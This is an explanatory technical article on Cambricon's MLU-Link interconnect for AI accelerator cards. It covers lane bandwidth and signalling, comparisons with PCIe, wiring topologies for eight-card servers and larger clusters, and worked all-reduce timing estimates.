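# MLU-Link: Cambricon's Interconnect for AI Training Cards

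## What is MLU-Link, and why do AI training cards need a link of their own?

MLU-Link is a proprietary connection that passes data directly between AI accelerator cards from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. MLU stands for Machine Learning Unit (WikiChip Fuse, *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator*), Cambricon's name for its accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run AI models. The chips' Chinese name is Siyuan (思元), so the MLU290 and the Siyuan 290 are the same chip. Cambricon's *MLU370-M8 Intelligent Accelerating Card Product Manual* (2021) describes MLU-Link as a link both between chips and between separate systems. The MLU370-M8 also connects to its host computer over the general-purpose PCIe bus, which uses separate pins from MLU-Link.

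Brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi founded Cambricon in 2016, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit*. It listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange on 20 July 2020, according to the exchange. The Beijing company designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. Its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), reports revenue of about 6.5 billion yuan, more than five times the previous year's, and its first full-year profit.

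### What accelerators exchange during training

Training a large model takes more memory and calculation than a single accelerator can provide. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They assumed 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because training also has to store each parameter's gradient (the direction and size of its next correction) and the running records of the optimizer, which applies the corrections. The total is about 6.5 terabytes, which would need 102 Nvidia H100 accelerators of 80 GB each if a fifth of their memory were held in reserve. The same formula gives 169 cards of 48 GB, the capacity of Cambricon's MLU370-M8. Calculation requires far more accelerators than memory does. Xu and colleagues estimated that finishing the training run in 60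 days would take about 18,500 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

Engineers have several ways to divide such a job, and each produces its own kind of traffic.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. The groups compute different gradients and must combine them before the next step. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the data from all participants and gives each one the total. In the common ring version, each of *n* accelerators splits its data into *n* pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, first to compute the sums and then to distribute them. Each accelerator sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its data in total.

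Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different accelerators. One stage sends its activations, the intermediate results of its layers, to the next stage, which sends back the corresponding gradients. The traffic runs only between neighbouring stages.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of a matrix multiplication, and none can start the next operation until they have combined their partial results, usually with an all-reduce. Models made of many specialized sub-networks, called "experts", also use expert parallelism, in which accelerators send each piece of text to the devices that hold the relevant experts and then collect the results.

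Large training runs combine these methods. *大模型计算系统* (陈, 李 and 李, 2024), a Chinese Academy of Sciences lecture on computing systems for large models, describes how BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 384 GPUs. Groups of four GPUs shared each layer, twelve such groups formed a pipeline, and eight copies of this 48-GPU pipeline ran in parallel.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest link. Xu and colleagues considered eight accelerators that share each layer of Llama 3.1 405B and process 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once. The intermediate result is about 268 MB, and in a ring all-reduce each accelerator has to send 470 MB. This requires an outgoing rate of 235 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per accelerator to finish in 2 milliseconds, or 470 GB/s to finish in 1 millisecond. Sending the same 268 MB once to the next pipeline stage within 2 milliseconds takes only 134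 GB/s. The time limits are illustrative, so these rates are order-of-magnitude estimates, not thresholds.

How often accelerators exchange data matters even more than how much they exchange. If each of the model's 126 layers needs two all-reduces, a single forward pass contains 252 of them, and the calculation waits for every one. Exchanging gradients moves more data. With 128 accelerators to each copy of the model, as in Meta's configuration, and two bytes per gradient, it works out to about 6.3 GB per accelerator. But that exchange normally happens once per training step, and much of it can overlap with calculation. 陈 and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tensor parallelism inside one server and using pipeline parallelism across servers. The lecture's first author, Chen Yunji, co-founded Cambricon, but the advice is common in the field and applies to any vendor's chips.

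### Why PCIe becomes a bottleneck

PCIe is the standard expansion bus in servers and the usual way to connect an accelerator to the central processor. Like MLU-Link, it consists of lanes, each with one channel for sending and one for receiving. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts PCIe 4.0 at about 2 GB/s per lane, or 32 GB/s in each direction for a 16-lane card such as the MLU370-M8. At that rate, the 470 MB in the tensor-parallel example would take almost 15 milliseconds instead of 2. PCIe 5.0 is twice as fast but would still need more than 7 milliseconds.

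PCIe's tree layout is also poorly suited to training. All devices connect under a single root, which suits a processor with many peripherals, but data going from one card to another has to travel up the tree and back down. Cards on the same branch share the bandwidth of the link above them, and an all-reduce makes this worse because every card sends data at once. The same lanes also carry training data and instructions from the host. Duan and colleagues cite a case in which combining gradients took more than 90% of training time, and they consider PCIe a poor fit for large-model training because of its bandwidth, latency (the delay before data arrives) and limited scalability.

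This argument is weaker for small models. When one card can hold the whole model, the cards mainly exchange gradients, and a slower link may be tolerable. MLU-Link matters most when engineers have to split the model itself across cards.

Vendors quote the bandwidth of such links in either bits or bytes, and for either one direction or both. Cambricon lists a maximum rate of 50 gigabits per second for each MLU-Link lane on the MLU370-M8. At eight bits to a byte, that is 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 GB/s in one direction, or 12.5 GB/s bidirectional, which counts sending and receiving together. Lanes are grouped into ports, and each port connects a card to one neighbour. A port on this card has four lanes.

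Cambricon specifies a total of 200 GB/s for the card, counting both directions, so the card can send at most 100 GB/s. Sending the 470 MB would therefore take at least 4.7 milliseconds, about a third of the PCIe 4.0 time but more than twice the 2-millisecond target. ZOMI's course slides on Cambricon's products, *寒武纪の产品形态*, list MLU-Link on the related MLU370-X8 card as having 3.1 times the bandwidth of PCIe 4.0. That ratio matches the specifications only if both links are counted in both directions, 200 GB/s against 64 GB/s. Comparing MLU-Link's two-way figure with PCIe's one-way figure would make MLU-Link appear six times as fast.

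### Scale-up and scale-out networks

Engineers distinguish two kinds of network in a training cluster. A scale-up network connects a limited number of accelerators with links fast enough for them to share the work of a single model layer. A scale-out network connects servers, or whole scale-up groups, into a larger cluster. It usually runs over InfiniBand or RoCE, a method of writing to another machine's memory over Ethernet with little work for the CPUs.

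The scale-out network reaches thousands of machines, but Xu and colleagues note that the fastest current network adapters carry only 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s), and that several accelerators may have to share one. The data also passes through several stages of switches, where it can meet congestion. For scale-up networks, which connect tens to perhaps hundreds of accelerators, they suggest hundreds of GB/s per accelerator and collective operations that finish within a few to tens of microseconds.

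A scale-up group has no fixed size and can extend beyond one server. The industry calls a group that fills a rack or more a supernode. The network has to keep up its speed across all the accelerators that work closely together, and whether it can depends partly on topology, the pattern of the wiring. In a ring, each card needs links to only two neighbours, but data for a distant card must pass through the cards between. A full mesh gives every pair a direct link, which for eight cards takes seven connections per card. A switched network sends traffic through separate switching chips, so cards need fewer direct connections, but the switches add cost and some delay.

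MLU-Link is hard to classify as purely scale-up or scale-out. Cambricon advertises "vertical expansion", another term for scale-up, to the size of a whole computing centre. It also offers clusters that need no switches, and mixed networks of MLU-Link and RoCE. By Xu and colleagues' standard, a computing centre would count as one scale-up group only if the link kept its bandwidth and delay across that distance, and the manual has no measurements of either.

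### From the MLU290 to the MLU590

Cambricon's earlier data-centre chips, the MLU100 and MLU270, were for inference, or running trained models. The MLU290 was its first training chip and, according to *首颗7nm AI芯片有多强?* on the trade site 华强电子网, the first to use its multi-chip link. Kang (2021), in *Cambricon's first AI training chip starts mass production with TSMC's 7nm process*, reports that the chip debuted on 21 January 2021 with the MLU290-M5 card, which uses MLU-Link, and the Xuansi 1000, a server with four of the chips. Wang (2021), in *Cambricon Announces New Generation AI Chip Siyuan 290*, cites a company announcement of the same day. Both report that communication bandwidth between chips rose to 19 times the MLU270's while peak computing power rose fourfold, which suggests that much of the design effort went into connecting the chips.

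Other sources, including ZOMI and a chronology that the broker 国海证券 (Sealand Securities) drew from company notices, date the chip to 2020. The most likely explanation is that the January event was the first public showing of a product already in mass production. Cambricon's annual report confirms that the chip exists and won an award in July 2021, but the report's product history gives no launch dates. By April 2021 the server maker Inspur had announced a machine with eight MLU290s, according to Huanqiu's *浪潮联合寒武纪发布AI服务器“扬子江”* (2021).

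The MLU370 followed within the year. Cambricon's manual for the MLU370-M8 is dated 22 June 2021, so the card's design was well advanced by then, though customers may not yet have been able to buy it. ZOMI dates the chip to 2021, while 国海证券 lists it under both 2021 and 2022. In a December reply to questions from the stock exchange, Cambricon (2022) treated the Siyuan 290 and 370 as products already on sale with different purposes. Cambricon's *2024年度环境、社会和公司治理报告* (2025), its environmental, social and governance report for 2024, lists the MLU370-X8 and MLU370-M8 as training cards, along with the older MLU290-M5, and the MLU370-S4 and X4 as inference cards.

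The MLU590 is much harder to date. ZOMI's slides give its release as "2023(?)" and list nearly all its specifications as "awaited". The same slides put the Xuansi 1000 in 2022, a year after its public showing, so even the tentative date for the MLU590 deserves little weight. The product list in Cambricon's report for 2024 does not include the MLU590, and the history of cloud products in its annual report for 2025 stops at the Siyuan 370. Stock analysts were nonetheless writing about the MLU590 as a product in the supply chain by the middle of 2025. Cambricon states in the annual report that it left out information whose disclosure could harm the company or related parties. It does not specify what, but the MLU590 would be an obvious candidate.

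### What the public documents cover

Most public information about MLU-Link comes from commercial sources. Stock-exchange filings are the best evidence for what Cambricon sells and how the business is doing, but they contain little about the link. The report for 2024 mentions interconnection between chips as a technical advance and names CNCL, the communications software for Cambricon's cards, but gives no performance figures for either. Press coverage of the 2021 launch largely repeats company claims, and the Inspur announcement is a joint promotion. Broker research and lecture slides compile specifications but contain some incorrect dates.

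The MLU370-M8 manual is the main technical source. It gives the link's pin assignments, signal rates and reference clock requirements, but no packet format, latency or measured throughput. The manual is version 0.9.1, is written in rough English, and contradicts itself. The specification table and the section on MLU-Link signals give the card four ports, but the connector table has six groups of eight lanes, possibly left over from another card's manual. Cambricon also refers readers to a "reference topology chapter" for wiring patterns, but the table of contents doesn't list one.

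Cambricon's developer site may have more material. A quick-start guide for an older card directs users to document downloads, online courses and a support forum (Cambricon, 2022). ZOMI considers the company's product manuals fairly detailed for a Chinese chipmaker, but urges it to disclose more of the architecture. Little independent research covers the link. In 2026, Xu and colleagues, including engineers from Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, compared eleven families of scale-up interconnect, several of them Chinese, but did not include MLU-Link.

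## How much data can MLU-Link carry?

The most detailed public figures for MLU-Link are for the MLU370-M8, from the 2021 product manual that Cambricon filed with the US Federal Communications Commission. The card has 16 lanes across four ports, and each lane carries up to 50 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, for a total of 200 GB/s in both directions combined.

| Unit | Calculation | Each direction | Both directions |
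|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | 50 Gb/s ÷ 8 | 6.25 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| One port | 4 lanes | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Whole card | 4 ports | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

The card reaches that total of 800 Gb/s each way only when it uses all four ports at once. A single port can send at most 25 GB/s to a neighbouring card, which is slower than the card's 32 GB/s PCIe connection. Sending the 470 MB in the earlier tensor-parallel example would take 18.8 milliseconds over one port, four times as long as over all four. The benefit of MLU-Link therefore depends on how well the wiring and the communications software spread traffic across the ports.

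The MLU370-M8 follows the Open Accelerator Module (OAM) standard, an industry format for accelerator modules that plug into a shared baseboard. Cambricon uses four lanes from each of four OAM lane groups and leaves the connector's remaining lanes unconnected.

### How a lane reaches 50 gigabits per second

Each of a lane's two channels is a pair of wires. MLU-Link sends bits over these wires using PAM4, or four-level pulse-amplitude modulation. The transmitter chooses among four voltage levels, each representing two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11). The simplest method uses two levels, one for 0 and one for 1. With PAM4, a lane needs only 25 billion symbols, or voltage settings, per second to carry 50 Gb/s. Each symbol lasts 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

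Within the same voltage range, the gaps between PAM4's four levels are a third as wide as the gap between two levels, so less noise can make the receiver mistake one level for another. The signal also weakens as it crosses the circuit board. Cambricon says the module meets a 14-decibel requirement, which is probably a limit on this loss. A loss of that size would leave about a fifth of the original voltage.

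The transmitter also needs precise timing. Circuits in the accelerator multiply the frequency of an external 156.25 MHz reference clock by 160 to reach 25 billion symbols per second. Small irregularities in the clock's timing, known as jitter, shift the edges of the symbols and make them harder to read. Cambricon limits the reference clock's jitter to 270 femtoseconds, less than 1% of a symbol's duration. Its limit for the card's PCIe clock is looser, at 500 femtoseconds.

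PCIe 4.0 sends one bit per symbol, at 16 billion symbols per second. The MLU370-M8 has 16 lanes of each kind, so MLU-Link's whole advantage comes from its lanes being about 3.1 times as fast (50 ÷ 16). PAM4 doubles the bits per symbol, and the higher symbol rate contributes the remaining factor of 1.56. Some of each link's capacity goes to overhead. PCIe 4.0 adds two bits to every 128 bits of data, which reduces its two-way 64 GB/s to about 63 GB/s before any packet headers. Cambricon does not specify MLU-Link's overhead. PAM4 links usually need error correction, and Ethernet lanes sold as 50 Gb/s run at 53.125 Gb/s to make room for it. If MLU-Link's 50 Gb/s is the raw rate and the link has the same overhead as Ethernet, the card can send about 94 GB/s of data instead of 100 GB/s. The 156.25 MHz reference clock can't be used to tell whether the raw rate is 50 or 53.125 Gb/s, because the symbol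 rates for both are whole multiples of it.

### The MLU290's 600 GB/s

ZOMI lists a much higher bandwidth of 600 GB/s bidirectional, or 300 GB/s each way, for the older MLU290. NVIDIA's *What Is NVLink?* gives the same maximum for the A100. At 300 GB/s each way, the 470 MB exchange would take about 1.6 milliseconds, within the 2-millisecond target.

Cambricon's launch claims support the number. They say bandwidth between chips is 19 times the MLU270's, or almost 20 times as reported by 华强电子网. The MLU270 plugs into a 16-lane PCIe 3.0 slot, according to Cambricon's quick-start guide, *MLU270 快速上手指引*, which describes no other connection between cards. Huawei slides list the bandwidth of such a slot as about 32 GB/s, counting both directions.

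MLU-Link's 600 GB/s is 18.75 times PCIe 3.0's nominal 32 GB/s, or 19.0 times the roughly 31.5 GB/s left after encoding overhead. The close match with Cambricon's claimed increase suggests that the company calculated it from the two specifications, with PCIe 3.0 as the baseline. If so, the arithmetic is sound, but part of the increase comes from comparing a new link with an old bus. MLU-Link is about 9.4 times as fast as the MLU290's own PCIe 4.0 connection.

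The contradictory connector table in the MLU370-M8 manual may also reflect the 600 GB/s figure. The table lists six groups of eight lanes, which at 50 Gb/s per lane would carry 2,400 Gb/s (300 GB/s) each way, or 600 GB/s in total. Cambricon may therefore have reused the table from a manual for the MLU290-M5.

This is an inference, but other details in the manual fit it. One temperature register includes a limit for HBM, a type of stacked memory. ZOMI lists HBM2 for the MLU290 but LPDDR5, a different type, for the MLU370-X8. The MLU370-M8's memory interface is 384 bits wide, while a single HBM2 stack normally uses 1,024 bits. The manual's pages also have a copyright date of 2020, although Cambricon created the document in June 2021. The date is weaker evidence because companies often forget to update copyright notices.

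The two descriptions differ in both the number of lanes and which lanes they assign to MLU-Link. Two of the four ports use OAM lane groups that the connector table does not assign to MLU-Link. A baseboard designer who followed the wrong table would connect the wrong pins.

Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification*, which defines OAM, includes a wiring pattern for modules with six ports, so the table could instead come from a general OAM template or an abandoned plan for the MLU370-M8. An MLU290-M5 manual with the same table would make the case much stronger, but none has turned up.

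### Why the newer card has a lower figure

The MLU370-M8 has a third of the MLU290's link bandwidth, and Cambricon is not known to have explained why. Cambricon sold the two chips for different purposes, so the newer one is not a straightforward successor.

The gap is smaller relative to computing power. ZOMI lists 512 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for the MLU290 and 256 trillion for the MLU370-X8, which has the same 200 GB/s link figure as the M8. Bandwidth fell by two thirds and peak computing power by half, so bandwidth per operation fell by only a third. The 16-bit integer figures give the same ratio. But a slower accelerator still sends the same amount of data when it runs the same model, so each exchange takes three times as long.

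Memory also limits how much an MLU370-M8 could gain from a faster link. Cambricon specifies 307.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the card. If the card reads everything it sends from memory and writes everything it receives back, a fully used 200 GB/s link takes up about 65% of that bandwidth, and a fully used 600 GB/s link would need almost twice what the memory can deliver.

Sources disagree about the bandwidth of the MLU370-X8, which has two MLU370 chips. ZOMI gives 200 GB/s for each card, while *国产算力芯片中军，迎接智算时代历史机遇*, a report by the broker First Shanghai Securities (2025), gives 200 GB/s for each chip, which would imply up to 400 GB/s per card. ZOMI's figure is more plausible, though neither source explains how it counted. The broker's report is also inconsistent about which product introduced MLU-Link, naming the MLU290 in one passage and the MLU370 in another.

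### The MLU590 and later chips

We found no MLU-Link bandwidth figure for the MLU590. First Shanghai Securities describes the chip as close to the A100 in overall performance and expects its successor, the MLU690, to double that performance, but its discussion includes no link speed for either chip. The MLU590's link speed can't be inferred from the A100's 600 GB/s, because overall performance depends on many things besides the link, and Cambricon has already released a newer chip with a slower link. Server specifications or procurement tenders may still provide a figure.

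Cambricon appears to be planning changes to the network. First Shanghai Securities reports that in April 2025 the company proposed a share sale to raise up to 4.98 billion yuan, with 2.9 billion yuan earmarked for a chip project that includes a switch chip for communication in large-model systems. The broker does not give the switch's bandwidth or say whether it would use MLU-Link.

| Product | MLU-Link bandwidth, both directions | Basis |
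|---|---|---|
| MLU290 | 600 GB/s | Reported by ZOMI; consistent with the launch claims |
| MLU370-M8 | 200 GB/s per card | Specified by Cambricon; matches the lane calculation |
| MLU370-X8 | 200 GB/s per card | Reported by ZOMI; First Shanghai Securities gives this figure per chip |
| MLU590 | No figure found | Listed as "awaited" by ZOMI |
| MLU690 | No figure found | Expected successor to the MLU590 |

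### Peak rates and measured throughput

All these figures are peak rates. ZOMI describes the MLU370-X8's 200 GB/s as communication "throughput", but the number matches the specification and ZOMI gives no test conditions. Cambricon's manual for the M8 has a general disclaimer about performance tests but no test of the link. The company also does not guarantee that it "tests all parameters of each product".

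The difference matters because real transfers rarely reach the specified rate. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the capacity on a chip's datasheet and the computing power a system delivers, and names the connections between chips as one cause of the gap. On a server with eight Nvidia H100s, it reports all-reduce scaling of 87% for 64 MB of data, 92% for 512 MB and 93% for 2 GB. These percentages may not hold for MLU-Link, but they show why a throughput figure should be given with its message size. Measurements on Cambricon hardware would also depend on the wiring and the number of cards.

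A server can use the MLU370-M8's management interface to read how heavily the card is using its PCIe connection and memory, and which PCIe speed and width are active. The interface's list of registers has no equivalent entries for MLU-Link, though Cambricon's monitoring software may provide this information another way.

### Latency and protocol

Bandwidth determines how long a large transfer takes, but every transfer also has a latency, which Cambricon's manual does not give for MLU-Link. Some Chinese competitors publish theirs. 钟 (2026), in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*, reports a latency of less than 150 nanoseconds between cards in Alibaba Cloud's 64-card M890 system.

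The missing latency figure matters more for small messages than for large ones. A ring all-reduce among eight cards has 14 steps, so an illustrative latency of 1 microsecond per step would add 14 microseconds. In the Llama 3.1 405B example with 8,192 tokens, that is negligible next to the 4.7 milliseconds an MLU370-M8 needs to send its data. When a model generates text one token at a time, however, each card sends only about 57 kilobytes per all-reduce. Sending that data would take about 0.6 microseconds at 100 GB/s, so latency would account for most of the total time. Communications software can use patterns with fewer steps for small messages, but it cannot eliminate the delay. The published bandwidth is therefore much more useful for assessing training with large batches than inference across several cards.

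There is also little public documentation of the protocol, the rules for packaging and delivering data. The manual doesn't give the packet format. It also doesn't explain how the link corrects or resends damaged data or how a busy receiver slows the sender down, both of which affect usable bandwidth and latency.

Cambricon also does not explain there whether a program on one card can read and write another card's memory with ordinary instructions, as Huawei's slides describe for Nvidia's NVLink, or whether software must set up each transfer as a separate copy. Direct access suits small, frequent exchanges because it avoids the setup time that separate copies would add to the link's own latency.

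## How are cards and servers joined into a training cluster?

The simplest way to wire an eight-card server is a full mesh, which links every pair of cards directly. This takes seven ports on each card, but the MLU370-M8 has only four. Eight M8s can therefore have direct links between at most 16 of the 28 pairs. Data between the other 12 pairs has to pass through a third card or take another route, such as PCIe.

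The M8 manual does not show how Cambricon wires eight cards, but with four ports per card, each even-numbered card could link directly to all four odd-numbered ones. Data between two even cards, or between two odd cards, would then cross two links. If each card sends equal amounts of data to the other seven, as can happen in expert parallelism, the data crosses 1.43 links on average. Relayed data takes up link capacity, so only about 70 GB/s of the 100 GB/s that a card can send is left for its own data.

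That estimate assumes perfectly balanced traffic and cards that can pass data straight from one port to another. The manual does not specify whether the M8 can pass data this way. If software has to copy relayed data through a card's memory, relaying also uses memory bandwidth.

A ring all-reduce avoids the problem because cards exchange data only with their neighbours in the ring. In the even-odd wiring, one ring can connect the cards in numerical order and another can connect them in steps of three (0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5). The rings share no links and together use all 16. Each link carries data both ways at once, so software can use both rings in both directions. Every card then sends four streams of 25 GB/s, each with a quarter of the data, and reaches its full 100 GB/s.

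A designer could also build full meshes of four cards. This takes three ports per card and leaves the fourth free to connect to a card in another group or server. This layout suits models whose layers fit on four cards, but each card can send only 75 GB/s within its group.

### How a card knows its place in the wiring

On an OAM system, most of these links are copper traces in the baseboard. The OAM connector has seven groups of lanes for links between modules, one for each of the other modules in a full mesh of eight. Cambricon uses groups 1, 3, 4 and 6 for the M8's four ports.

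The module must also identify the card at the other end of each port. Five pins named LINK_CONFIG indicate the wiring pattern, and five named MODULE_ID indicate the slot. Resistors inside the module hold each pin at a high voltage unless the baseboard pulls it low, so each set of five pins has 32 possible codes. Cambricon does not list the codes for the wiring patterns. The OAM standard defines the same pins for every module, so their presence does not prove that the M8 supports more than one pattern.

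### Growing beyond one server

Cambricon's manual offers two ways to build a larger cluster: MLU-Link alone, without switches, or MLU-Link combined with a RoCE network at 100 Gb/s.

Without switches, the cards have to connect directly to each other. One possible layout for 64 M8s is an eight-by-eight grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. Each card needs exactly four ports, and the builder can add cards without buying switches. But the most distant cards are eight links apart, and the average distance is about four links. If every card sends equally to all the others, each has only about 25 GB/s for its own data. An all-reduce is much less affected, because each card again needs to exchange data only with its neighbours.

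Cable length also limits cluster size. 梁卡尔 (2026) writes in *怎么一窝蜂就来了这么多“超节点”？* that copper connections are stable up to about 3 metres. Optical links reach tens of metres but are still expensive. Cambricon claims that MLU-Link can expand to the size of a computing centre. That would require either optical links or a layout in which every cable runs between neighbouring racks, and the M8 manual describes neither.

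The RoCE connection is easier to extend because it uses ordinary Ethernet switches. It carries 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) in each direction, half the rate of one MLU-Link port and an eighth of the card's total. Servers can exchange gradients over this connection, but it is too slow to suit tensor parallelism well.

The manual does not explain where the RoCE port is. Its pin tables list PCIe and MLU-Link signals but no separate Ethernet pins. The port could be on a network adapter elsewhere in the server, which the card would reach over PCIe, or it could share lanes with MLU-Link. Sharing lanes would reduce the bandwidth between cards, so a cluster designer would need to know which arrangement the card uses.

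### The Xuansi 1000, MLU370-X8 and MLU590 systems

The Xuansi 1000 holds its four MLU290 chips in a 2U chassis, about 9 centimetres high. It also has external MLU-Link connections, so chips in different chassis can exchange data without going through a conventional network.

Four chips are easy to wire in a full mesh, which takes only three links per chip. If the MLU290 has six ports, as the leftover connector table in the M8 manual suggests, each chip could use three inside the chassis and three outside. At 50 GB/s per port in each direction, the chassis could then send 600 GB/s to its neighbours. This estimate depends on the inferred port count, and no public figure for the external connections has turned up.

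With six ports per chip, each MLU290 in Inspur's eight-chip server could connect directly to six of the other seven. A full mesh would require seven ports per chip.

The two-chip MLU370-X8 is a PCIe card with no OAM baseboard to provide the wiring, so Cambricon supplies a bridge that joins the cards' MLU-Link connectors. The bridge connects four cards, or eight chips. An eight-card server therefore has two bridged groups, and data moving between them has to use PCIe unless they have another link. Software can reduce this PCIe traffic by combining data within each group first. When engineers split individual layers of a model across cards, it is best to keep each layer within one group.

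Cambricon has not published the wiring of MLU590 servers, and the number of cards per server is uncertain. Cambricon lists Universal Base Boards among its board products in its annual report for 2025, but does not specify which chips they carry. These boards hold several OAM modules and provide their power management and cooling support. By selling the boards as well as the modules, Cambricon could set the MLU-Link wiring itself instead of leaving it to each server maker.

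Cambricon also sells complete clusters. It supplies the accelerator cards or servers and the management software, while partners supply network and storage equipment. The network between servers may therefore differ by customer, even when the cards are the same.

### Switches, supernodes and later chips

A switch chip would remove much of the difficulty of wiring cards directly to each other, as NVSwitch does in Nvidia's systems. Cambricon has said since 2025 that it intends to develop one.

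In April 2025, Cambricon proposed a share sale to fund a chip project that includes the switch. The company issued its prospectus, 寒武纪's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), in May and completed the sale in October, raising 3.985 billion yuan, about a billion less than the original maximum. In August, Cambricon warned investors about its soaring share price and stressed that it had no new-product plan, according to the news site DoNews.

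The annual report, published in March 2026, lists four kinds of chip that Cambricon intends to develop for large models: training chips, inference chips for language models, inference chips for models that also handle images or other media, and switch chips. It gives no launch date, port count or bandwidth for the switch, and does not connect it to MLU-Link by name. The description could fit either a switch for a scale-up network or an Ethernet switch for linking servers.

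In August 2026, chairman Chen Tianshi told investors that Cambricon's sixth-generation processor design and instruction set were also still in development, as 快科技 (2026) reported in *第六代AI处理器研发中！寒武纪官宣*. He said the new generation would be optimized for training and running large models, but the report includes nothing about the link between chips.

*从秀单卡到建体系，WAIC 见证国产算力系统性进化* (陈杨园, 2026) describes supernodes that competitors Huawei, T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit), MetaX and ZTE displayed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. T-Head's system puts 128 chips in one cabinet. The article does not mention Cambricon, but that does not prove the company has no supernode. Cambricon may be supplying one privately, though no public announcement has turned up.

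How much this matters depends on the customer. 梁卡尔 attributes the rush towards supernodes partly to limits on individual Chinese chips, whose makers have restricted access to advanced manufacturing and high-end memory. Combining more chips makes up for some of that weakness. But the article also reports doubts within the industry, because most commercial uses need only 8 to 16 cards. A supernode can draw 400 kilowatts and cost hundreds of millions of yuan. Eight M8s draw 2.4 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server, and several such servers could fit in an ordinary air-cooled rack. Direct wiring may be good enough for customers running small and medium-sized models, but training a very large model is harder this way, especially if it relies on expert parallelism.

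### How CNCL chooses a route

Training programs call an operation such as all-reduce, and CNCL, Cambricon's communications library, carries it out over the available connections. The programs do not normally choose between MLU-Link and PCIe themselves.

How two cards communicate depends first on whether they are in the same server. ZOMI lists three ways for accelerators in the same server to communicate: a proprietary direct link, PCIe and shared memory. Cards in different servers can use ordinary TCP/IP networking or RDMA (remote direct memory access), which includes InfiniBand and RoCE. For a Cambricon system, the sensible order is MLU-Link where two cards have a working connection, then PCIe, then a copy through the host's memory. If the cards are in different servers and have no external MLU-Link connection, CNCL would use RDMA where the network supports it.

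The operator usually chooses between InfiniBand and RoCE when buying the network. ZOMI rates InfiniBand as the fastest and most expensive option, and RoCE as cheaper with comparable performance. The library then uses whichever adapters it finds.

Besides picking a connection for each pair of cards, the library has to arrange the cards into rings or other patterns. A poor arrangement can waste most of the hardware's bandwidth. On eight M8s, for example, a single one-way ring would use one port's sending capacity and leave three idle.

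Cambricon's public reports do not give the rules CNCL uses for these decisions. In its annual report, Cambricon says that in 2025 it added several algorithms to its communications library to make large clusters faster and more stable, and improved its tools for locating faults. It also reports significant gains in communication for large-scale expert parallelism, but gives no figures for any of these claims.

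### A worked all-reduce

The benefit of a faster link is easiest to see in an example. Suppose eight cards train a model with 7 billion parameters using data parallelism, and each gradient takes two bytes. Every card then has 14 GB of gradients to combine with the others'. The ideal time for a ring all-reduce is

time = 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S*/*B*

where *n* is the number of cards, *S* is the amount of data on each card and *B* is the rate at which a card can send. With eight cards, each has to send 1.75 × 14 = 24.5 GB.

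| Connection | Rate in one direction | Ideal time |
|---|---|---|
| MLU-Link, all four M8 ports | 100 GB/s | 0.25 s |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.77 s |
| MLU-Link, one M8 port | 25 GB/s | 0.98 s |
| RoCE, one 100 Gb/s port | 12.5 GB/s | 1.96 s |

These times are calculated, and real ones would be longer because the formula leaves out latency, protocol overhead and the time cards need to add the numbers together. The first row assumes the wiring and CNCL keep all four ports busy throughout. The PCIe row assumes every card gets its full 32 GB/s, although cards often share part of the route. The RoCE row assumes one network port per card.

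At 16 bytes per parameter, a complete copy of the model with its gradients and optimizer records takes 112 GB, more than twice the M8's 48 GB. Engineers can divide the optimizer records among the eight cards. With the usual split of two bytes for the parameter, two for the gradient and twelve for the optimizer, each card then needs about 38.5 GB, plus room for activations. The cards still exchange the same amount of data. They first combine the gradients so that each card receives the eighth it updates, and then share the updated parameters.

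A larger cluster can use both networks. Take four servers with eight M8s each and a RoCE port for every card:

1. The cards in each server combine their gradients over MLU-Link, and each keeps an eighth of the result. This takes 0.12 seconds.
2. Each card combines its 1.75 GB share with the matching cards in the other three servers over RoCE, which takes 0.21 seconds.
3. The cards in each server exchange the finished shares over MLU-Link, which takes another 0.12 seconds.

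The total is about 0.46 seconds. A single ring through all 32 cards would take about 2.2 seconds because its RoCE connections would limit its speed. MLU-Link helps even when the gradients cross a slower network, because it reduces how much each card sends over that network. Software can shorten the process further by sending the first pieces between servers before the others are ready.

### Measured results

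No public measurement that isolates MLU-Link has turned up. A suitable test is the all-reduce benchmark described in the *User Guide* for FlagCX, an open-source library that provides a common communications interface for chips from different makers. The benchmark assigns one process to each accelerator, runs warm-up rounds and then times transfers of different sizes. The example command uses two processes and doubles the transfer size from 128 KB up to 4 GB. It shows how to run the test and is not a result for Cambricon cards.

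If two M8s have only one direct link, a two-card result close to 25 GB/s in each direction would mean the link works well, even though that is only a quarter of the card's advertised sending rate. An eight-card test would show more about the wiring and CNCL. To isolate MLU-Link's contribution, a tester could run the same all-reduce on the same cards with MLU-Link switched off, forcing the data over PCIe.

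Published information about training is even less specific. Cambricon reports that training performance improved across several kinds of model in 2025, but gives no card counts or speeds. According to 快科技, as of August 2026 the company had finished adapting five Chinese model families for inference and was still adapting and optimizing DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan models for training. Brokers compare the MLU370-X8 with a 350-watt Nvidia RTX card, but the comparison covers single-card performance, which does not depend on links to other cards.

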